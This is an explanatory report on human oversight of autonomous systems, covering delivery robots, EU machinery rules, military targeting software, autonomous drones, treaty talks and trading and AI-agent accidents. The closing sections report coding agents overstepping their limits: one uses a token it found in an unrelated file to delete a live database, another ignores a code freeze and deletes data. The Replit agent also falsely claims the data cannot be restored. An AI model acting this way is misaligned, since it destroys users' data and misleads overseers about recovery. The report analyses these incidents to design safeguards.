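Delivery robots have been working among the public for much longer. Most are boxes on four or six wheels, waist-high or smaller, that carry food at about walking pace. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, reported more than 2,700 robots and 9 million deliveries by late 2025.

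Delivery robots don't fall over when they lose power, and delay is less of a problem for their remote drivers. At 4 mph, a robot covers about half a metre in 300 milliseconds, so a person can drive one from another continent. Kiwibot did this on the Berkeley campus in California. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Kiwibot's workers in Colombia sent each robot new directions every five to ten seconds and handled up to three robots at a time.

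Starship says its robots drive autonomously 99% of the time. If a robot needed a person for the other 1%, the fan-out, or number of robots per person, would be at most 100. The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because it may be a share of distance. If robots need help mainly where they are stuck, 1% of the distance could take much more than 1% of the time.

A stuck robot can seriously harm someone without hitting them. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. She was left in the road as the traffic lights changed, and the university suspended the trial. Like Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout, the robot had stopped where it was unsafe to stop. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood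 posted a video of a Serve Robotics robot that got in his way and collided with him.

Such cases don't show how common the problem is. The companies publish delivery totals, but the rate of problems per encounter with a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement would be more useful, just as the rate per encounter with a road closure would be for Waymo's cars.

Cities and states have responded very differently. In 2017, San Francisco limited the city to nine robots and required a person within 30 feet of each, which removes most of the reason for using one. Toronto banned them from its pavements in 2021 after disabled residents objected. Pennsylvania gave delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians in 2020 and allowed them to weigh up to 550 pounds empty. In Chicago, where Coco and Serve were running robots under a city trial, thousands of residents petitioned in late 2025 to suspend the trial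 until the city released its data on safety and accessibility. The request seems reasonable, since trials are run largely to collect such data.

### The supervisor in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. It has specific rules for *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning machines that travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger, unless it stays inside a protected enclosure, which a pavement robot can't do.

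Where relevant, the machine must also have a *supervisory function*, which sends information to a remote supervisor and lets them order the machine only to start, stop, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the area around it, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and raise an alert when the supervisor needs to intervene because of a danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

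The regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch constantly, and it doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so it would not by itself prevent a queue like the one in San Francisco. NEO's operators also do far more than give the permitted orders. When an operator folds laundry through NEO, the robot is under remote control rather than in autonomous mode, so the rules for remotely controlled machines would matter instead.

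In a home, the requirement that a supervisor have a complete view would conflict with blurred pictures and no-go zones. The owner could perhaps supervise the robot from a phone, which would keep strangers from seeing into the home but put an untrained person in charge of a machine that must balance to stay upright.

It isn't clear that these rules will apply to NEO. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules already cover them. NEO connects by Wi-Fi and 5G, and 1X's preorder terms allow only "personal, domestic use". 1X plans to start selling outside the United States in 2027, and it could argue that NEO is a household appliance, as a robot vacuum cleaner is. If that argument succeeded, NEO would have to meet the safety objectives of the radio equipment rules, which don't require a supervisor.

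## Targeting systems and autonomous drones in war

The EU's machinery rules do not cover weapons, and no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Armed forces have reduced real-time oversight in two ways. They use software that proposes targets for people to approve, and they launch weapons that select and strike a target, sometimes after the operator has lost contact. News reports often call both "AI weapons", but with the software people decide whether to approve a proposed target, while with the weapons they decide whether to launch before the target has been selected.

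| Arrangement | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets, such as Maven | Whether to strike each target, and with what | Minutes to months before impact |
| Drone that completes its final approach alone | Which object to hit | Seconds before impact |
| Weapon that selects its own target after launch | The area, the kind of target and the moment of launch | Minutes to hours before impact |
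| Air defence in automatic mode, such as Patriot | Whether to switch on automatic fire, and whether to stop a launch | Before an attack, then for a minute or less |

### How Maven proposes targets

Palantir, an American data company, built the Maven Smart System for the US military. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The user picks a target, compares the flight time, distance and fuel of the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models help analysts query the data in ordinary English.

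With Maven, targeting takes far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The exercises are weak evidence for CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, because a small team can match a large one's output and still be worse at noticing that a building on the target list is no longer a barracks.

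### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

That would be the time spent on each decision only if one person had handled the targets one after another, starting that morning. Suppose 100 analysts split 1,000 targets and each worked ten hours that day. Each target would get an hour of one analyst's attention. If one commander in the same operation then had to approve the whole list in a 12-hour shift, each approval would get 43 seconds. The average also leaves out the months planners can spend studying fixed sites, such as bases, before a war.

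The pace of strikes also varied within the day. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports about 900 missiles in 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds, but several missiles may hit the same target.

The average is more useful for estimating how many people careful checking would need. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours. In a team of 20, like the one in the exercises, each person would need to work 25 hours, so the team could not have done that much checking on the day.

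Officials' accounts are better evidence of how much time people had to confirm targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials said that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation.

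### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images analyzed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that the school had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

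Planners entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. According to CNN's three sources, senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck it, for "expediency".

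The Pentagon had also cut the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten of these specialists to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

### Who or what was at fault

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, stale imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes the Pentagon's investigators found. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions. It isn't clear why the users expected this.

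Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account from its own sources. It reports that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

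Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

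These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The false record came from people, and Maven passed it on. If the officials are right about what users expected, the planners were relying on a check that nobody had built. The approver may also have been working through a long list of mostly sound targets, which encourages people to approve out of habit. We learn from Amodei's statement who was responsible for the decision, but very little about how carefully anyone made it.

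It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Long before AI, the United States relied on outdated records and bombed the wrong buildings, including the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped up strikes based on faulty intelligence and left fewer chances to verify it. That explanation seems the most plausible, but it rests largely on accounts from anonymous officials.

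The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A UN fact-finding mission had by then found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

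Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the older version was defective.

Review after strikes has been weak too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks need records of what the software did, but according to Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, the US military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on AI.

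### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Weapons that can fire without approval for each target are much older than Maven. The Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them as aircraft or missiles. The crew must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. Automatic mode is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

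On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

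Ten days later, a Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

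The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly planes, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those planes were two of the eleven objects Patriots shot at. Even a rare misclassification can account for a large share of the launches when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

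### How jamming takes the pilot out

In Ukraine, radio jamming has pushed both armies toward drones that can finish an attack on their own. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio link with noise and works best when the pilot most needs control.

A radio signal weakens with the square of distance. Suppose a pilot is 5 km from a vehicle that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 1 km from the vehicle, it is 4 km from the pilot, so the jamming is (4/1)² = 16 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 100 metres it is (4.9/0.1)², or about 2,400 times as strong. Flying low also puts hills and trees between the drone and its pilot.

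One way to keep the pilot in control despite radio jamming is to send commands through a thin optical fibre that the drone unreels behind it. The spool adds weight, though, and the fibre can snag or break.

The other solution is *terminal guidance*. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's software then tracks that patch of the image and steers toward it. At 60 mph, the last 500 metres take about 19 seconds. A person has chosen the target, but if the link fails during those seconds, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view or a soldier surrenders. The software may also lose the target and follow something else.

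When a drone finds its own targets, its operator may never see what it hits. Narrow forms of such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars whose signals it detects. Finding a camouflaged truck by camera is much harder than detecting a radar signal. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets and choose among them by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, but that would not show how often Russia used this ability or how well it worked.

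### How reliable the drones are

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate and between one and two at 75%, which explains why the Ukrainian and Russian armies both want the technology. Her figures come from people working on the drones, not from controlled trials.

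Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine's government bought in 2024, or about half a percent. The number has grown since, and in 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Neither army publishes how many of its drone strikes finish without a pilot in control.

Software does less well when it has to find the target itself. Air Force Times quoted a developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center as saying that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. It also cited 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Maven has improved since then, so those figures are out of date.

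All these figures describe how often a drone hits or recognises the right target. Civilians are at risk when software mistakes something harmless for a target, and that error rate is much harder to find. Suppose an area contains ten tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. If the software recognises 45% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, it will pick out about four or five tanks and four civilian vehicles. The same software would be far safer on a stretch of front line that civilians had left.

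### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems with human supervisors are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

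The directive does not require a person in the loop. The United States told the UN in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer might exercise that judgement by deciding to launch a Harpy into an area with no civilian radars. This flexibility lets one policy cover very different weapons, but it makes a breach hard to identify.

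Under the directive, a drone that is meant to strike only targets chosen by an operator must not choose new ones if it loses contact with the operator. Terminal guidance can satisfy this rule because the pilot has already marked the target.

The Minab school strike falls outside the directive's main concern because people selected the target. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) reported that people selected all the targets in the war, in line with Pentagon policy. Requiring a human to choose each target would not have protected the school.

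Suppliers have tried to set limits too. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and CSIS reports that in 2026 the company refused to drop the ban. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk", which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the label in court.

### Meaningful human control

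Supporters of a treaty often ask for *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group, and says it was central to the UN debate by 2014. The term still has no agreed definition, and the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous.

One definition of meaningful human control is the ability to make informed choices in time to influence what a system does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, drawn from a theory of moral responsibility. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, including reasons not to act, and somebody must be able to recognise its behaviour as their responsibility.

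The term is vague, which is a problem for a treaty, but it identifies what went wrong in Minab. According to public accounts, a person had the authority to refuse the target but lacked the information to see why they should. The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance may have better control, even though they can't intervene at the end of the flight, because they have just seen the target.

### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

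The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more concrete rules in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where civilians are not present. States would have to limit how long these weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make, and ensure that a person can supervise them and intervene.

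These rules would probably permit Patriot to defend against missiles under supervision, but they would forbid a drone from hunting for soldiers by itself. A drone searching for tanks in an empty area could meet most of the conditions. However, armies want such drones because of jamming, which would also make it hard to keep a supervisor who can intervene.

### The arguments against a treaty

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States has made the same argument and added that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths by striking more accurately. India has warned that a new treaty could widen the technological gap between countries. Opponents of a ban also say it is too early to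 prohibit something states cannot yet define.

The claim about accuracy may be true, but early experience doesn't support it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American use of AI targeting, in Somalia, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That early system helped people choose targets, so the finding is weak evidence about modern drones that choose their own.

Existing law applies, and the UN mission relied on it to assess Minab. But officers who launch an autonomous weapon must judge in advance how it will behave toward objects they haven't seen, and the law sets no limits on the area or duration of its use. The objection that autonomous weapons lack a definition is also weaker now that the Pentagon's directive has a workable one.

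Verification is probably the hardest problem for a treaty restricting autonomous drones. A drone that strikes only marked targets and a drone that finds its own can have the same camera, motor and processor, so an inspector might have to examine the software, which an army could replace the next day. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection scheme, but those weapons offered less of an advantage than drones do in Ukraine.

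### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the convention's review conference, which began in Geneva on November 16, 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding treaty within a year.

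A UN arms conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the result to opposition from Russia and the United States.

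The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Because consensus is required, Russia can block the result again. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

Supporters could instead take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A majority of states used the Assembly to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

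## Knight Capital in 2012 and PocketOS in 2026

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to set its limits beforehand because it may be impossible to recall. Firms have a similar problem with software that trades shares or manages databases, because it can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds.

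### How Knight made four million unwanted trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that trading, reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The trouble was in SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges.

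SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg afterward. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old feature's *flag*, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if the server had the old code. Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

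The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them, so nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in one small company, Wizzard Software, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

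Senior staff noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading.

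In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This was sensible, because the trouble had started on the new code's first day and undoing the latest change is often the quickest repair. But orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks, which it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million. According to Wagner, Knight also took a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position. The following July, Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

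### Order limits, trading pauses and kill switches

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires these brokers to have controls that block any order exceeding "pre-set credit or capital thresholds". The controls must also catch orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

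The rule doesn't say how high the thresholds should be. The SEC's staff left that to each firm's "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq.

Knight had limits, but most of them couldn't stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to the software that sent orders. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It gave no alerts and didn't display the limits, so a person had to remember each one and notice when a figure passed it. Another control blocked orders priced too far from the market, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

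The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate of the losses that better controls would have prevented. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, and it lost about 7 cents per dollar of those positions. The estimates below assume that both rates were constant. The $200 million limit and the five-minute disconnection are hypothetical and included for comparison.

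| Control | When it would have acted | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician checks all eight servers | Before August 1 | None |
| Staff act on the emails | Before the market opens | None |
| The $2 million account limit blocks new orders | After 1 second | $140,000 |
| A $200 million limit for the whole firm blocks new orders | After 81 seconds | $14 million |
| A person disconnects SMARS | After 5 minutes | $51 million |
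| Exchanges pause stocks whose prices jump | At various times, in some stocks only | Most of the $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, because a firm can sell a small position without moving the price much.

The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. This would have caught the mistake more directly than a money limit. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, any purchase beyond that was wrong, however small. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

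A *trading pause*, or circuit breaker, halts one stock for a few minutes after a sharp price move. American exchanges introduced these pauses after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices briefly collapsed. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said the pauses halted some of the stocks Knight was trading and helped to limit the impact. But a pause protects investors from a wild price in one stock and does not cap a firm's total orders. Knight's trading helped to move prices by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, and the firm could keep trading many of the others.

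Few of Knight Capital's trades could be reversed. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, City A.M. reported in *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

A *kill switch* cuts off all of a firm's orders, or all the orders from one system. It can work automatically when the firm passes a limit, or a person can operate it. An automatic switch set at either of the limits in the table would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Somebody might have hesitated to use a manual one, because SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and shutting it down would have stranded customers' orders before anyone knew what was wrong. Knight could have decided beforehand when to shut it down, with a rule such as "disconnect if this account passes $50 million and nobody can explain why within a minute".

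Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The fine was far less than the 2012 accident had already cost the firm.

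### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a separate setup for testing changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do this it needed a *token*, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains.

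The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups.

Crane places this on Friday, April 24, the day after Railway promoted a product for AI agents. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

Railway gave its version in a company post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post agrees with Crane about the request but disputes his claim that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that Crane's had the widest access available. He also conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.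 Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about the tokens Railway offered, but right that its design had put him at risk.

The second difference concerns the backups. Crane found that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups he could see, as Railway's documentation had said it would. His most recent usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

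Crane announced on April 27 that the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". Probably almost nothing was permanently lost, then, although Crane's first post had said three months of bookings were gone. The deletion still disrupted business that Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

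Before the accident, Railway already kept a volume's data for 48 hours if a person deleted it through the website, but it deleted the data immediately if a program sent the same instruction. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website, according to the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After Crane's post, Railway extended the delay to deletions made by programs.

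Much of the publicity concerned the agent's "confession", a reply to Crane that listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. As Live Science pointed out, a language model generates text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and Crane had just asked it to explain a disaster. The request the agent sent is better evidence. Crane's main conclusion doesn't depend on the confession. The agent's written instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless asked, but its access allowed it to run them.

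### Replit's code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had found the same gap between instructions and access in July 2025, when he spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

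During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries. It responded by running commands that deleted the live database, including records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin made the deletion public on July 18, according to SFist (2025).

The freeze was only text in a conversation, so the agent kept all its access. The test and live versions of the app also shared a database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

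The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. This was false, and Fortune reported that he recovered it himself. A person who believes a machine's account of its own accident may miss the chance to reverse it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began giving each app separate test and live databases and limiting the agent to the test one by default. It also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans with users but cannot change anything. SaaStr doubted in its review that this mode would enforce a freeze. But with the live data out of the agent's reach, breaking a freeze would do much less harm.

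### Reaction time against the speed of harm

A stop button prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

If harm builds up gradually, even a late stop prevents some of it. Popper (2012) calculated that Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved around $100 million. Knight's staff saw the growing position almost immediately but spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was and what to do. They had enough time to act, so a clear rule for disconnecting SMARS would have helped even without faster equipment.

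Nine seconds is one three-hundredth of that. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing, though his own post doesn't mention watching it. An observer who took three seconds to read the command, five to realise that it affected the live database and two to press stop would have been a second too late.

The real margin was probably even smaller, because pressing stop in Cursor halts the agent but doesn't recall a request that Railway has already received. Someone watching would have had a better chance to stop the agent earlier, when it started searching unrelated files for a token, if they knew that the task didn't call for one. Crane doesn't say how long the search took.

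Other accidents fall in between. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that pace, someone who stopped it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of the files. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, switched off her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her emails. She had told it to confirm before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

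Bainbridge advised that a chemical plant process which can fail within seconds needs an automatic response, and the same applies to a database. People can't reliably react in nine seconds, but a company can design its systems so that the harm is smaller, slower or easier to undo.

### Controls set in advance

A *narrow credential* limits what a program can do even if it misunderstands its task. If the token at PocketOS had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request. Limiting the token to one project might not have been enough, because a token that manages the live service's domains has to work on the live project, which may also contain the database. This is why Crane asked for tokens limited by type of operation as well as by where they work.

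Narrow credentials take more time to manage because somebody has to work out what each task needs, create a token for it and replace the token when the task changes. The agent will also stop more often because it lacks a permission, perhaps at two in the morning when nobody is there to grant it. Operators may be tempted to avoid this by creating one powerful token, but the next agent can then find it in the file where it is stored.

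*Delayed deletion* gives people time to react. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him far more time than he needed. A delay works less well for data that people seldom look at. If an agent deletes an old archive on a Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone has noticed. The deletion may also take the service offline until somebody reverses it, and the delay is useless if the same token can permanently delete the data before the delay ends.

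Many legitimate programs rely on immediate deletion. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts had always expected Railway to carry out an instruction as soon as it accepted the token. With a 48-hour delay, a team that creates and discards 300 test databases a day would always have 600 unwanted ones in storage, which someone would have to pay for. Private information that a customer wants erased would also remain for two more days.

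Backups are the last resort, so they have to be out of reach of whatever destroys the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that kept copies in more than one Google region. The deletion removed those too, and only a backup with another company saved the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season, which had taken months of work. Companies also have to practise restoring their backups to make sure they can do it after such an accident.

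A separate backup costs money to store and is one more copy of customers' data to protect. It also lacks any changes made since the last copy, which average half a day's work if the backup runs nightly. If Crane had kept a nightly backup with another provider, his customers would have been missing at most a day of bookings, instead of three months, while they waited for Railway.

Separating test systems from live ones, as Replit did, also has a drawback. Some faults appear only with real data, and an agent that works only with invented customers may never find them. One compromise is to let the agent read the live database but not change it. Replit's documentation now includes a sample request for such a "read-only query". With read-only access, the agent can't delete live data, but it can still see private records.

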